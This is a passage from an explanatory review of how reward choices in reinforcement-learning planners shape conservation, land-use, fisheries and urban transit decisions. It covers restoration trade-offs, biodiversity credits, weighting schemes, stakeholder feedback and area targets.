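Switching from the carbon-only policy to the balanced one gives up roughly a fifth of the carbon, but restored cells then include most of the species the carbon-only policy misses. Switching from the balanced policy to the biodiversity-only one gives up much more carbon and adds only a few species. The balanced plan was also about 1% cheaper than the carbon-only plan and 16% cheaper than the biodiversity-only plan.

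The carbon figures are rough. The researchers estimated the carbon in each tree from the maximum size of its species, then rescaled the results to match a published average for the forest. The comparison between policies is therefore more informative than the number of tonnes.

The carbon-only policy chose long stretches of the coast, while the biodiversity-only policy chose scattered areas, and their selections overlapped by only 34.5%. Since each policy restored about 30% of the forest, two random selections would overlap by about 30%, so the best places for carbon were only slightly more likely than other places to be the best for threatened species. The balanced map overlapped with the carbon-only map by 63% and with the biodiversity-only map by 53.3%.

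Errors in the data also affect which cells are chosen. When the researchers added random errors to the carbon and cost data, the lowest overlap between repeated runs of the same policy fell from 74% to 51%. Such errors could therefore change about half the chosen cells, although the researchers found that the broad priorities stayed similar. A government could start with the cells that appear in nearly every run, and check costs and species on the ground before buying the rest.

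The mostly-carbon policy was not among the three, so nobody knows whether a biodiversity weight of 0.1 would be enough in the real forest. The researchers also don't compare their maps with those from an earlier study of restoration planning in the same forest, *Strategic approaches to restoring ecosystems can triple conservation gains and halve costs*, which reported an eightfold increase in cost-effectiveness. Running both methods on the same data would show what CAPTAIN adds.

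### Paying for species as well as carbon

Many restoration projects fund themselves by selling carbon credits. A credit represents one tonne of captured carbon, wherever the trees grow, so buyers looking for the lowest price push projects towards cheap land. Silvestro and colleagues asked what would happen if projects could also sell biodiversity credits, one for each species that leaves the threatened categories.

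If C is the carbon gained, S the number of species credits, χ the price of a unit of carbon and β the price of a species credit, then

profit = (χC + βS) / cost − 1.

The researchers set χ so that the carbon-only policy exactly covers its costs when β is zero. The following example uses round numbers close to the study's averages, with the price of carbon set to 1.

| | Carbon only | Mostly carbon | Biodiversity only |
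|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration cost | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Units of carbon | 800 | 720 | 400 |
| Species credits | 70 | 170 | 190 |
| Profit if β = 0 | 0% | −10% | −50% |
| Profit if β = 0.8 | 7% | 7% | −31% |
| Profit if β = 1 | 9% | 11% | −26% |
| Profit if β = 4 | 35% | 75% | 45% |

At a price of 0.8, the carbon-only policy earns 800 + (0.8 × 70) = 856 and the mostly-carbon policy earns 720 + (0.8 × 170) = 856, so a developer who cares only about profit would be indifferent between them. The mostly-carbon policy covers its costs at a lower price, about 0.47, but the carbon-only policy earns 4% at that price because it also receives some species credits. The price therefore has to rise above 0.8 before the developer has a reason to switch.

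Silvestro and colleagues also found parity at 0.8 for the mostly-carbon policy and at 2.6 to 3.5 for the three policies with more weight on biodiversity. Elsewhere they give 1.2 for the mostly-carbon policy, which conflicts with the 0.8 and may be the same ratio inverted.

These prices do not mean that a species is worth less than a tonne of carbon, because carbon and money have arbitrary units in the simulation and the calculation assumes that carbon sales can pay for restoration. According to Silvestro and colleagues, however, restoration companies often report that the added costs of biodiversity work make them uncompetitive in the carbon market.

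### Credits by the hectare in Colombia

Colombia already has a market in biodiversity credits. Companies that damage ecosystems must compensate for the damage, and can do so by buying credits from habitat banks, areas that an operator restores or preserves for this purpose. Each credit is equivalent to one hectare of protected land managed by the bank, according to BIOFIN, a United Nations biodiversity finance programme. Silvestro and colleagues contrast this credit with their own because, under the Colombian scheme, a hectare earns the same credit however many species benefit.

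Payment by the hectare gives landowners the same incentive as CAPTAIN's area reward. If restoring a hectare of poor pasture costs $1,000 and a hectare of river forest costs $5,000, a bank earns more from the pasture at any price per credit, even if only the forest has threatened species. The rules partly limit this, because a bank must match the type of ecosystem the buyer damaged. But as with ecoregions, the bank can still look for the cheapest land of the right type.

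Colombia's voluntary credits, which companies and individuals buy without any legal obligation, are smaller and take more into account. Sarmiento, Galindo Ruiz and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines for Structuring Projects that Generate High Integrity Biodiversity Units*, describe the version sold by their company, Terrasos. Each unit represents 10 square metres, conserved for at least 20 years. The number of units that a project can issue depends on:

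- how threatened the ecosystem is;
- how much the project connects natural areas;
- how far the local community shares in running and profiting from it;
- how long it lasts;
- how much of the land needs restoration rather than preservation.

A project with the lowest score on all five factors can issue 54.7% fewer units than one with the highest. The threat score ranges from 0.12 for an ecosystem that is not threatened to 0.20 for a Critically Endangered one. None of the factors counts species, so two projects with the same scores and area receive the same number of units even if one has ten threatened frogs and the other has none.

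Few people have bought these units so far. According to the Green Finance Institute's *Habitat Banks, Colombia* (2024), the first project issued 62,063 of them in 2022 and had sold 1,072 by the time of the report, at an average of $30. Most transactions were for a single unit. The institute also warns that the same land could be counted twice, once in the voluntary market and once in the compulsory one.

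The Biodiversity Credit Alliance (2026), a coalition backed by the United Nations, defines a credit as a measured unit of positive outcome that lasts and would not have happened otherwise. A hectare is easy to measure but may not meet the rest of the definition. A species that has left the threatened categories comes closer, but confirming its recovery can take many years, and a landowner needs money now to plant trees. Terrasos partly addresses this delay by releasing units in stages as a project reaches ecological and management milestones that an independent verifier checks.

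Proving that the improvement would not have happened without the project is also harder in a real forest than in CAPTAIN. The simulated forest stays the same without restoration, so every improvement counts as a result of the project. A real forest may already be recovering, and the Green Finance Institute notes disagreement in Colombia over how to credit land that is partly forested or in early regrowth.

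### The same weight can mean different things

The effect of each weight in CAPTAIN's reward also depends on how its component is scaled. Suppose two plans cost 100 and 120. With a reference budget of 200, their budget rewards are 0.5 and 0.4, a difference of 0.1. With a reference budget of 1,000, they are 0.90 and 0.88, a difference of 0.02. At the same weight of 0.5, the difference in cost affects the total reward five times as much with the smaller reference budget.

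Silvestro and colleagues describe their reference budget as "arbitrarily large", so a weight of 0.5 may have had little influence. In the Atlantic Forest, all the policies bought cells across most of the price range. The expensive cells may have been worth their price, or the budget reward may have been too weak to keep the planner from buying them.

It also matters how often the program rewards the same carbon gain. Suppose a forest recovers 1% of its lost carbon at every step. If the reward is the increase at each step, it adds up to 0.30 over 30 steps. If the reward is the total recovered so far, given again at every step, it adds up to 4.65. The formula printed in the restoration paper subtracts the previous step's reward from the total recovered so far, which gives 2.4. The same carbon weight could therefore have up to about 15 times as much effect under one of these rules as under another.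 The program gives the biodiversity reward for current coverage at every step.

The results also suggest that the biodiversity reward was an average rather than a sum in training. The mostly-carbon policy's carbon income covered about 90% of its costs, compared with about 50% for the biodiversity-only policy. With a sum, the mostly-carbon policy would probably have stored little more carbon than the biodiversity-only one.

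A safer way to set weights is to first find the best result possible for each objective alone. Moreno-Faguett, Castillo-Mandujano and colleagues did this for Chile in *Navigating Spatial Trade-offs in Restoration Planning*, using an exact solver on 812,910 one-square-kilometre units. They calculated the best possible plan for each of four objectives: lower extinction risk, carbon storage, water supply, and the chance that restoration would survive fires, invasive species and human pressure. They then searched for a single plan that came as close as possible to all four results, measuring each shortfall relative to the best result for that objective. A 10% shortfall in carbon therefore counts the same as a 10% shortfall in water, whatever their units.

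Adding the fourth objective, the chance of lasting success, changed 16.6% of the selected units. It raised the plan's score on that objective by 11.1 percentage points but reduced carbon storage by 4.1 points and water supply by 2.4. CAPTAIN assumes that every restored cell recovers, so its weighted sum has no term for the risk that restoration fails.

### Compromises that no weights can find

Even with sensible units, a weighted sum can miss good compromises. Suppose a planner can restore a coastal forest, an inland forest, or half of each. Each half would be too small to keep all its species, and would store less than half as much carbon as the whole forest.

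| Plan | Carbon | Species |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal forest | 10 | 0 |
| Inland forest | 0 | 10 |
| Half of each | 4 | 4 |

With equal weights of 0.5, restoring either the coastal forest or the inland forest scores 5, and restoring half of each scores 4. If carbon has the higher weight, the coastal forest scores more than 5, and if species have the higher weight, the inland forest does. The planner never restores half of each, whatever the weights, although many people would prefer that plan.

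All three plans are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The set of such plans is the Pareto front. When the front bulges outwards, suitable weights can reach any plan on it. When part of the front curves inwards, as in this example, the front is called non-convex, and no weights can reach the plans in that part. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) argues more broadly that weighted sums cannot always adequately express what a user wants.

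*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes an alternative called Chebyshev scalarisation, which favours the plan whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. The ideal here is 10 for carbon and 10 for species. Each whole-forest plan falls short by 10 on one measure, whereas the half-and-half plan falls short by 6 on both, so the half-and-half plan is chosen if the weights are equal. In the tests of *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a smooth version of this method worked most reliably when the front was strongly non-convex. The ideal point is usually unknown in reinforcement learning, so the program had to estimate it during training.

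*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may choose at random. In the example, choosing between the two forests by coin toss gives an average of 5 for carbon and 5 for species, which is better than restoring half of each. But a region is restored only once, and after the toss it has either the carbon or the species. The guarantee also does not cover CAPTAIN's restoration policy, which always takes the highest-ranked cells instead of choosing at random.

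The problem is probably smaller on a large map. A planner who chooses thousands of cells can usually fill most gaps in the front by mixing cells that are good for carbon with cells that are good for species. Gaps are more likely where a benefit appears only above a threshold, for example if an eagle needs 200 connected cells and gets no benefit from 100. The restoration study tested only five sets of weights, too few to show whether its front had such gaps.

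### Adding what local people want

None of the three rewards includes the preferences of the people who live on the land. Silvestro and colleagues propose adding these to CAPTAIN through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that AI companies use to make language models give answers people prefer. CAPTAIN would first draw up plans from the ecological and cost data. Local people would comment on the plans, the program would turn their comments into a reward, and the researchers would retrain the policy, repeating the process until the plan was acceptable.

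This is still only a proposal. Silvestro and colleagues posted the preprint in November 2025 and revised it in August 2026. It has not been peer reviewed and reports no field results.

People could give feedback in several forms. In the simplest, they compare two plans and say which they prefer. The program then uses the Bradley-Terry model to give each plan a score u, such that

probability of preferring plan 1 = exp(u₁) / [exp(u₁) + exp(u₂)].

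If three-quarters of people prefer plan 1, its score is higher by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If 99% prefer it, the difference is about 4.6. These numbers measure how consistently people choose one plan over the other, not how much they would gain or lose. A plan that slightly inconveniences almost everyone can score worse than one that takes away the livelihoods of a quarter of the residents.

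People could also mark places on a map, such as a hunting ground or a sacred grove. The program would smooth these marks into a surface that adds to or subtracts from the reward of nearby cells. Smoothing is reasonable for a hunting ground with vague edges, but for a sacred grove it may weaken the penalty at the grove and spread the rest over land that nobody objected to using. A firm rule that excludes the grove would be safer. A language model would convert the third form, written and spoken comments, into numbers.

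A weight, α, sets how much all this feedback counts relative to the ecological reward. At α = 0 the feedback has no effect, and as α rises, local preferences can outweigh the protection of species. The researchers suggest trying several values to show how much each one reduces the conservation benefit. Choosing a value is then a political decision, and the people affected could reasonably ask to take part.

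### Helping the group that is worst off

Local people often disagree. Suppose the government can restore a forest where people hunt, restore farmland, or restore part of each. Hunters and farmers have rated each plan from 0 to 1.

| Plan | Farmers | Hunters | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the hunting forest | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Restore the farmland | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
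| Restore part of each | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A planner who maximises the average restores the hunting forest, which leaves the hunters with almost nothing. Silvestro and colleagues consider giving vulnerable groups a higher weight, but in this case that only shifts the harm to another group. The planner restores the hunting forest if the hunters' share of the weight is below about 54%, and the farmland if it is above. No weights lead to the shared plan, for the same reason that none led to half of each forest in the carbon example.

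The researchers therefore prefer the max-min rule, which chooses the policy that makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible:

π* = the policy π with the highest value of minᵢ Rᵢ(π),

where Rᵢ is the satisfaction of group i. This rule selects the shared plan, because its lower score is 0.45.

The ecological reward can still change the decision. Suppose it is 0.6 for restoring the hunting forest, 0.5 for restoring the farmland and 0.4 for restoring part of each, and the planner adds α times the lower satisfaction score. At α = 0.5, the totals are 0.65, 0.60 and 0.625, so the planner restores the hunting forest despite the max-min rule. It chooses the shared plan only when α is above about 0.57.

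The rule also requires a way to compare satisfaction between groups, which pairwise choices do not provide. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two plans' scores, so adding 1 to all the hunters' scores would fit their choices equally well. Their scores would then be 1.1, 1.7 and 1.45, the farmers would be the less satisfied group under every plan, and the max-min rule would restore the hunting forest. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking each group to compare every plan with the present situation, scored as zero. They would still have to decide whether one point means the same to a hunter as to a farmer.

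A group can exploit the rule by exaggerating its dissatisfaction. If a mining company rates every plan near zero except the one that leaves its concession alone, the rule favours that plan. The result also depends on which groups the researchers recognise. If women who gather plants in the forest count as part of the hunters' group, a good score for the hunters can hide a poor one for the women. Silvestro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no plan that satisfies groups with deeply opposed interests, and suggest using the program to produce several tolerable plans for people to discuss.

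### Whose preferences the program learns

The researchers warn of elite capture, in which the most vocal, accessible or digitally skilled people supply most of the feedback and the program treats their wishes as everyone's. The max-min rule protects a group only if the group's scores come from its ordinary members. If a village leader who expects a job in the new reserve answers for the whole village, the program will record the village as satisfied even if most villagers are not. The researchers recommend workshops in local languages, which would help, as would private interviews with people who seldom attend meetings.

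Before asking real people for feedback, the researchers would test the software on simulated stakeholders, so that communities don't waste time on software that doesn't work. Language models would play local officials or community representatives and comment on draft plans. The tests would show how much feedback it takes to change a plan, which form of feedback works best, and what happens when stakeholders contradict each other.

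Silvestro and colleagues insist that these simulations must never replace real consultation, partly because the text used to train language models contains little Indigenous knowledge. But even a technical test can influence the consultation. If the simulated villagers give clear written answers, the researchers may choose a written survey, even if real villagers would explain themselves better while walking the land or pointing to a map. The final choice of format should therefore come from trials with people.

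Learned preferences are also a proxy, for how people will fare under the plan. The program learns from opinions about a few drafts, then searches for plans that score higher, and these plans may look unlike anything people have judged. Training can then exploit errors in the learned scores, as it did in the language models that learned to give longer answers. Showing people each new plan and collecting fresh opinions limits the problem, provided they have time for several rounds and can reject the result.

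Opinions also depend on what people receive in return. Hunters might oppose a reserve until the government offers them a share of tourism income, as in Zimbabwe's Campfire project, or stronger rights to their remaining land. Scores collected before the offer would steer the planner away from a forest that the hunters were willing to protect. If the government later broke its promise, scores collected after the offer would overstate the hunters' support. Researchers running a field trial would therefore need to return some years later and ask whether people still accept the reserve, including people whose answers the program never used.

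## Rewards in land-use, connectivity and harvest planning

CAPTAIN's rewards have counted species, hectares or carbon. Researchers applying reinforcement learning to other environmental decisions have chosen different measures, such as the monetary value of land, habitat connectivity, catch size, or the number of people who would use a metro station. These are also proxies, and most of the studies did not test what their proxy left out.

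### Ecosystem-service value beside Lake Malawi

Lake Malawi has more than 1,000 species of cichlid fish that live nowhere else, and deforestation, farming and unplanned building threaten the land around it. In *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin*, Yao (2026) trained a planner to rearrange land use in a 25 × 25 km area on the western shore. Water covers 45% of this area, crops 25%, rangeland 20% and buildings 8%. Trees cover only 0.3%, or about 190 hectares.

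The planner tries to maximise ecosystem-service value, a monetary estimate of what people gain from land, including food, clean water, flood control and recreation. Measuring this value everywhere would be slow and expensive, so economists often use benefit transfer, which takes per-hectare values from studies of similar land elsewhere and applies them to every hectare of the same class.

Yao took the ratios between classes from a global synthesis of more than 300 case studies, then converted them to local prices using a study that valued the services of the Lake Chiuta wetland in southern Malawi at $554 per hectare per year. The reward uses each price divided by the highest one.

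| Land class | Value ($ per hectare per year) | Value in the reward | Can the planner change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wetland | 1,136 | 1.00 | No |
| Open water | 554 | 0.49 | No |
| Crops | 332 | 0.29 | Yes |
| Buildings | 295 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Trees | 238 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Rangeland | 184 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Bare ground | 0 | 0.00 | Yes |

The local study has no effect on the plan. If Lake Chiuta's services had been worth $100 per hectare instead of $554, every price would fall in the same proportion, and dividing by the highest price would give the same values. The reward therefore depends only on the global ratios and one adjustment to the price of crops. The ratios put that price at $246, below the price of buildings, but Yao multiplied it by 1.35 to represent regenerative agriculture.

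The planner works on patches of 10 × 10 cells, each covering 25 hectares. The state records how much of each cell is under crops, buildings, trees, rangeland and bare ground. An action converts up to five hectares of one cell from one of these classes to another. The planner cannot add crops or buildings to a cell beside water. Yao trained it with PPO for 1.5 million steps, and the reward for each action was the resulting change in the total value of the patch.

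Suppose a cell is entirely rangeland and has 60 native plant species, only 10 of which would survive in a crop field. The cell is worth 25 × $184 = $4,600 a year as rangeland and 25 × $332 = $8,300 a year as cropland. Ploughing it would therefore raise the score by $3,700 a year, even though the cell would lose 50 species. Building over it would also raise the score, as would replacing a forest with crops or buildings.

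This reward does not account for complementarity. Every hectare of rangeland has the same value, so the score would rise by just as much if those 50 species grew nowhere else. The value per hectare also stays the same however little of a class remains, so the last hectare of forest in the region is worth no more than the first.

### Three versions of the Lake Malawi reward

Yao added five spatial terms to the ecosystem value. Three of them reward the planner for grouping land of the same class together, with a weight of 1 for trees, 2 for buildings and 4 for crops. A penalty with a weight of 6 discourages crops and buildings beside water, and a bonus with a weight of 5 rewards trees there. The grouping score for a class is

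C = ln(1 + Σᵢ sᵢnᵢ),

where sᵢ is the share of cell i in that class and nᵢ is the sum of the shares in the four neighbouring cells.

Yao presents these terms as a way to encourage habitat connectivity, but the weights favour cropland, and larger fields do not help forest animals. Suppose a patch has two adjacent cells of modifiable land, well away from water. If one class fully covers both, C = ln(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.10. As forest, the pair scores 0.42 for ecosystem value plus 1.10 for grouping, or 1.52. As cropland, it scores 0.58 + (4 × 1.10) = 4.98. As rangeland, which has no grouping bonus, it scores only 0.32. The logarithm makes the bonus for each extra cell smaller as blocks grow, so the advantage of crops is less extreme in a patch that already has large fields.

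Beside water, the terms have the opposite effect. If a cell of crops has one neighbouring cell that is all water, replacing the crops with trees removes a penalty of 6 × ln 2 and earns a bonus of 5 × ln 2. This is a gain of 7.6, while the loss of ecosystem value is only 0.08. The planner restores trees along the shore because of these two weights, even though the prices favour crops. The penalty applies only to cells that touch water, so fields 500 metres from the shore incur none, even if their fertiliser drains into the lake.

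Yao compared three versions of the reward:

| | Ecosystem value only | With spatial terms, crops at $246 | With spatial terms, crops at $332 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main change | More buildings | Mixed | More crops |
| Pattern of new buildings | Widespread | Clustered | Clustered and limited |
| Trees near water | No clear increase | Increased | Increased |
| Yao's rating of ecological realism | Low | High | High |

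The first version apparently also priced crops at $246, since Yao describes buildings as the most valuable class the planner could choose. If so, sprawl was the correct solution to the problem as set, because the price of each class is constant and converting every permitted hectare to the highest-priced class gives the highest score.

The price of crops matters just as much. Raising it from $246 by more than 20% puts it above the price of buildings. When Yao raised it by 35%, the main change in the plan shifted from buildings to crops. A planner who doubts the figure for regenerative farming therefore has reason to doubt the map. The comparison between the first version and the others is less precise because Yao trained the first version with different settings.

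The simulation also has an environmental safeguard that can never take effect. It is meant to end an episode if the land loses too much evapotranspiration (the water that soil and plants return to the air), but Yao set the permitted loss at 100%.

On 24 test patches, the trained planner raised the total value by an average of 8.5, while random actions lowered it by 4.8. A greedy program, which tried every permitted action and took the one with the largest immediate gain, raised the value by 12.95 and beat the trained planner on every patch. Yao suggests that the trained planner did worse partly because its input did not include the location of water, although the reward depended on it. The 24 patches are shifted copies of far fewer places, so they give less evidence than 24 separate sites would.

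The greedy result suggests that this problem did not need reinforcement learning. Nothing in the simulation changes unless the planner changes it, so there are no future threats to anticipate. Yao did not test how any of the plans would affect plants, fish or water quality. A simple first check would be to overlay species' range maps on the land before and after the changes and count how many species lose most of their habitat.

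### A reward for connected habitat

Many animals need to move between patches of habitat to feed or find mates. Equihua, Beckmann and Seppelt (2024), in *Connectivity conservation planning through deep reinforcement learning*, trained planners to restore land so as to join these patches. They used two standard indices. The Integral Index of Connectivity is

IIC = (1/A²) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ / (1 + nᵢⱼ),

where A is the area of the whole landscape, aᵢ and aⱼ are the areas of two patches, and nᵢⱼ is the number of links on the shortest route between them. A link exists if two patches are closer than a chosen distance. Pairs with no route between them add nothing.

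The Probability of Connectivity Index replaces the count of links with a probability:

PCI = (1/A²) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼpᵢⱼ.

Here pᵢⱼ is the chance that an animal can travel from one patch to the other by the best route, and it falls exponentially with distance. The index is the probability that two animals placed at random in the landscape both land in habitat and can reach each other.

The first test used a map of 11 × 11 cells from a mining area in New Caledonia. The state was the map, each action restored one cell, and the budget was five or six cells. The planner received a reward only at the end, equal to the IIC divided by the number of separate patches. Dividing by the number of patches steered the planner toward joining them, but it also changed the objective. A plan with an IIC of 0.06 and three patches would score 0.020, while a plan with a lower IIC of 0.05 but only two patches would score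 0.025.

In this test, the change did not stop the planner from finding an optimal solution for both budgets. Equihua and colleagues confirmed this with restoptr, an exact solver for restoration problems. Training took about four minutes, while the exact solver took about one minute for five cells and ten minutes for six. They acknowledge that the time comparison may be unfair because of the hint in the reward, and recommend exact methods wherever they are practical.

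The second test used a landscape of 249 × 249 cells in Mexico, each 250 metres across. The planner could restore square blocks of forest at a cost that depended on the existing land use. Its reward was the percentage increase in the PCI. After 28 hours of training with PPO, its plan raised the index by 66% while restoring 0.2% of the available land.

Equihua and colleagues knew of no software that could find the optimum for this map, so they compared the plan only with random ones. The plan did much better, but the trained planner in the Lake Malawi study also easily beat random actions and still lost to a greedy program. A greedy program would therefore be a useful comparison here, although recalculating the index for every possible block would be slow.

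### When connections do not help a species

Equihua and colleagues cite studies in which these indices predicted where species occur, so connectivity is a reasonable goal. But the index has only one setting for how far animals can travel, and that distance differs enormously between species.

Suppose a landscape of 100 square kilometres has two forest patches of 10 square kilometres each, 2 km apart. The planner calculates the index for an animal that has a 50% chance of crossing 2 km. It restores a narrow strip that reduces the gap to 1 km. The table shows how much the index would rise for three different animals, ignoring the strip's small area.

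| Animal | Distance it has a 50% chance of crossing | PCI before | PCI after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle | 200 m | 0.0200 | 0.0206 | 3% |
| Animal assumed by the planner | 2 km | 0.0300 | 0.0341 | 14% |
| Bat | 20 km | 0.0387 | 0.0393 | 2% |

The beetle still cannot cross the gap, and the bat already could. A planner that scored the result for the beetle might instead close one gap completely, while one that scored it for the bat might restore a larger block of forest regardless of gaps.

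For the Mexican map, Equihua and colleagues combined mangroves, rainforests and temperate forests into a single habitat class. Joining a mangrove to a temperate forest therefore raises the index as much as joining two mangroves of those sizes, although a crab that lives among mangrove roots gains nothing from a connection to the forest.

Both indices also favour large patches because they multiply areas together. If two patches of 100 hectares become fully connected, the sum in the PCI can rise by up to 2 × 100 × 100 = 20,000, compared with only 50 for two patches of 5 hectares. A rare plant that survives only in the small patches therefore has almost no influence on the plan. A connection may even harm some species, for example by letting an introduced predator reach the last population of a ground-nesting bird.

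Equihua and colleagues did not simulate any species, so the 66% increase does not show how many animals would move or survive. They warn that a reasonable-looking reward can be badly misaligned with the true objective. Planners could check for this by calculating the index separately for several species, each with its own habitat and travelling distance, and looking for species that gain nothing.

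### Ecosystems near a tipping point

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues were among the first to demonstrate reinforcement learning for conservation. They trained planners to manage the textbook fishery, whose best policy is known, and to protect an ecosystem from collapse. They used TD3, an algorithm that, like PPO, trains one network to choose actions and others to evaluate them.

The simulated ecosystem starts in a healthy state. As a measure of environmental stress slowly rises from 0.19, the ecosystem declines only a little until it collapses at about 0.215. It then recovers only if the stress falls to 0.165, so reducing it to just below 0.215 is not enough. Random shocks can also make the ecosystem collapse before the stress reaches 0.215.

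At each step, the planner observes the condition of the ecosystem, X, and chooses how much effort, A, to put into reducing the stress. Its reward is

bX − cA²,

where b is the benefit from a healthier ecosystem and c sets the cost of action. Because the cost depends on the square of the effort, an effort of 4 in one year costs 16c, but an effort of 1 in each of four years costs only 4c in total.

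Lapeyrolerie and colleagues compared the trained planner with a rule that exactly cancels each year's deterioration. The rule costs little, but it leaves the ecosystem as close to the tipping point as it started, and random shocks eventually pushed most of the simulated ecosystems past it. The trained planner spent much more at first and moved the ecosystem further from the tipping point. It had overtaken the rule by about the 200th step. A fairer comparison would be with a fixed rule that first reduces the stress by a safe margin and then holds it there.

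In 3 of 100 simulations, the ecosystem almost completely collapsed and the planner stopped spending on it. Giving up can be the right decision under this reward, because the rescue may cost more than the benefits it would restore. But the reward measures benefits in proportion to the ecosystem's condition and has no term for anything irreplaceable, so the planner would abandon the ecosystem at the same point even if it were the last home of a frog species. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues did not test other rewards in this example, though they say a badly chosen objective could cause unexpected damage.

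They also applied the planner trained on the textbook fishery to records of Argentine hake from 1986 to 2014, when the stock fell steeply. It would have set quotas much lower than the actual catches in most years and eventually closed the fishery. This comparison cannot show whether the stock would have recovered. The reward counts only fish caught, so it leaves out how a closure would affect crews and their towns.

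### Later work on fishing rules

*Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024) models walleye, a freshwater fish, in the lakes of Alberta. The simulated population has 20 age classes. In most years the number of young fish varies moderately, but in one year out of 40, on average, it is 10 to 30 times the usual level. *Fish and Fisheries* published the study in 2025, according to the Quantitative Fisheries Center's *Reinforcement Learning Informs Harvest Control Rule*.

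Each year, the planner receives an estimate of the total weight of fish in the lake, and in one version also their average weight. Both estimates have random errors of about 10%. It then chooses what fraction of the fish people may catch. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues trained policies with PPO for three different rewards:

- the total weight of the catch;
- the sum of each year's catch raised to the power 0.6, which favours steady catches;
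- the weight of caught fish older than ten years, for anglers who want trophies.

Catching 1 unit in each of two years scores 2 under both rewards. Catching 2 units in one year and none in the other also scores 2 under the first reward, but only 2^0.6 ≈ 1.52 under the second.

They compared the trained policies with three simpler rules. The first sets the catch at the same fraction of the stock every year. The second, the standard precautionary rule based on Canadian government guidance, bans fishing when the stock is low and raises the permitted fraction gradually to a maximum as the stock recovers. The third is the precautionary rule with its thresholds and maximum tuned by computer. The table shows the average score over simulations of 1,000 years.

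| Fishing rule | Total catch | Steady catch | Trophy fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fraction every year | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Standard precautionary rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Tuned precautionary rule | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Neural network, total weight only | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Neural network, total and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

The policies' total-catch scores differ little compared with the standard deviation between simulations, which is 23 to 25. But some policies fish steadily and others in bursts. Managers could therefore choose among them for other reasons, such as steady work for guides and hotels, without losing much of the catch.

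The neural network had a clear advantage only for trophy fish and when it was given the average weight. A low average weight shows that a large generation of young fish has arrived. The network stops fishing until those fish are old enough to count as trophies, then harvests up to about three-quarters of the vulnerable fish in a short burst. The simpler rules cannot do this because they cannot distinguish many small fish from a few large ones.

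The tuned precautionary rule did worse than the constant-fraction rule for trophy fish, even though a constant fraction is a precautionary rule with its thresholds set to zero. The tuning must have missed a better solution, so the comparison slightly understates how well simple rules can perform. Even the best simple rule in the table performed far worse than the network.

This study goes further than the others in testing how the objective changes the policy. However, its main results score each policy only on the reward it was trained for, so they do not show how much steadiness a trophy policy gives up or how often it leaves anglers with no fishing. None of the rewards counts other species in the lake, such as the fish that walleye eat. A food-web model in *Maintaining ecological stability for sustainable economic yields of multispecies fisheries* (2025) suggests that this omission matters.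 In that model, catching several similar species from the middle of the food chain could combine high lasting returns with little ecological damage, a strategy that an agent rewarded for only one species could not discover.

Work from 2026 points to two further difficulties, the first of which is the choice of algorithm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tested several learning methods on a simple fishery that dynamic programming could solve almost exactly. On a measure where lower is better, a method that estimated how the fish population grows scored between 12 and 43. Q-learning, which learns the value of each action without estimating population growth, scored between 842 and 991. TD3 also works without such an estimate, yet it came close to the optimum in the earlier textbook fishery, so success on one simple problem is little evidence of success with other methods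 or on slightly different problems.

The second difficulty is that real fisheries change. *Detecting declines in fish stocks would help prevent the collapse of fisheries* (University of Montpellier, 2026) reports research linking faster ocean warming to abrupt falls in the productivity of fish stocks. The walleye simulation has good and bad years, but its underlying productivity never changes, so the planner is never trained on a lasting decline. *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* (2026) compared rules for three stocks whose productivity does change. Rules that adapted to those changes kept more fish in the water during poor periods and allowed larger catches when conditions improved. Training a walleye policy under similar changes would show whether it keeps its advantage.

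### Access and transit scores in cities

Urban planners use similar methods, with rewards that stand in for residents' welfare. A 2023 model by Zheng and colleagues arranges land uses to improve access to services and green space. Access is easy to calculate from a map, but living near a clinic does not help people who cannot afford to use it.

In *Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) redesigned the areas around two metro stations in Shanghai. The state is a network of land parcels, roads and stations. For each land use on a list, the planner chooses a parcel and decides how much floor space to build there. The reward, calculated at the end, weights building density near the station at 0.5, predicted metro use at 0.25, limiting demolition and construction at 0.2, and the mix of land uses at 0.05.

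At Xintiandi, a station in central Shanghai, the PPO planner scored 1.04, compared with 0.58 for the best of four other optimisation methods. The density term gives offices three times the weight of homes, and office density alone supplied about 80% of the total reward. Predicted metro use, the purpose of building near a station, rose by only 14% over the existing layout. When Yang and colleagues raised the weight on metro use to 0.8, predicted use rose by 50%.

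They also asked 19 people with backgrounds in transport and land-use planning to set the weights. The panel more than halved the weight on density, and the planner's lead over the next-best method fell from 78% to 13%.

Most of the panel liked the density of the resulting plan for Xintiandi. But some thought it ignored the area's history and could have been designed for any station, and others worried that tall offices would make the streets hotter and less shaded. Yang and colleagues suggest using such comments to revise the weights or constraints and running the program again. A limit on building density might reduce the heat, but no choice of weights can give credit for shade or local character, because the reward has no term for either. The panel also did not represent residents who might have to move, and the reward omits their rents and the cost of finding another home.

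## Area targets in international conservation policy

In 2010 the member governments of the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to protect a fixed percentage of the world's land and sea by 2020. In 2022 they raised the target to 30% by 2030, a commitment usually called "30 by 30" or 30x30. A government that is short of the target can get closer to it by protecting cheap land, as CAPTAIN's area policy did in simulation. To find out whether governments do this, researchers have studied where reserves are and how much damage they prevent.

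### The wording of the two targets

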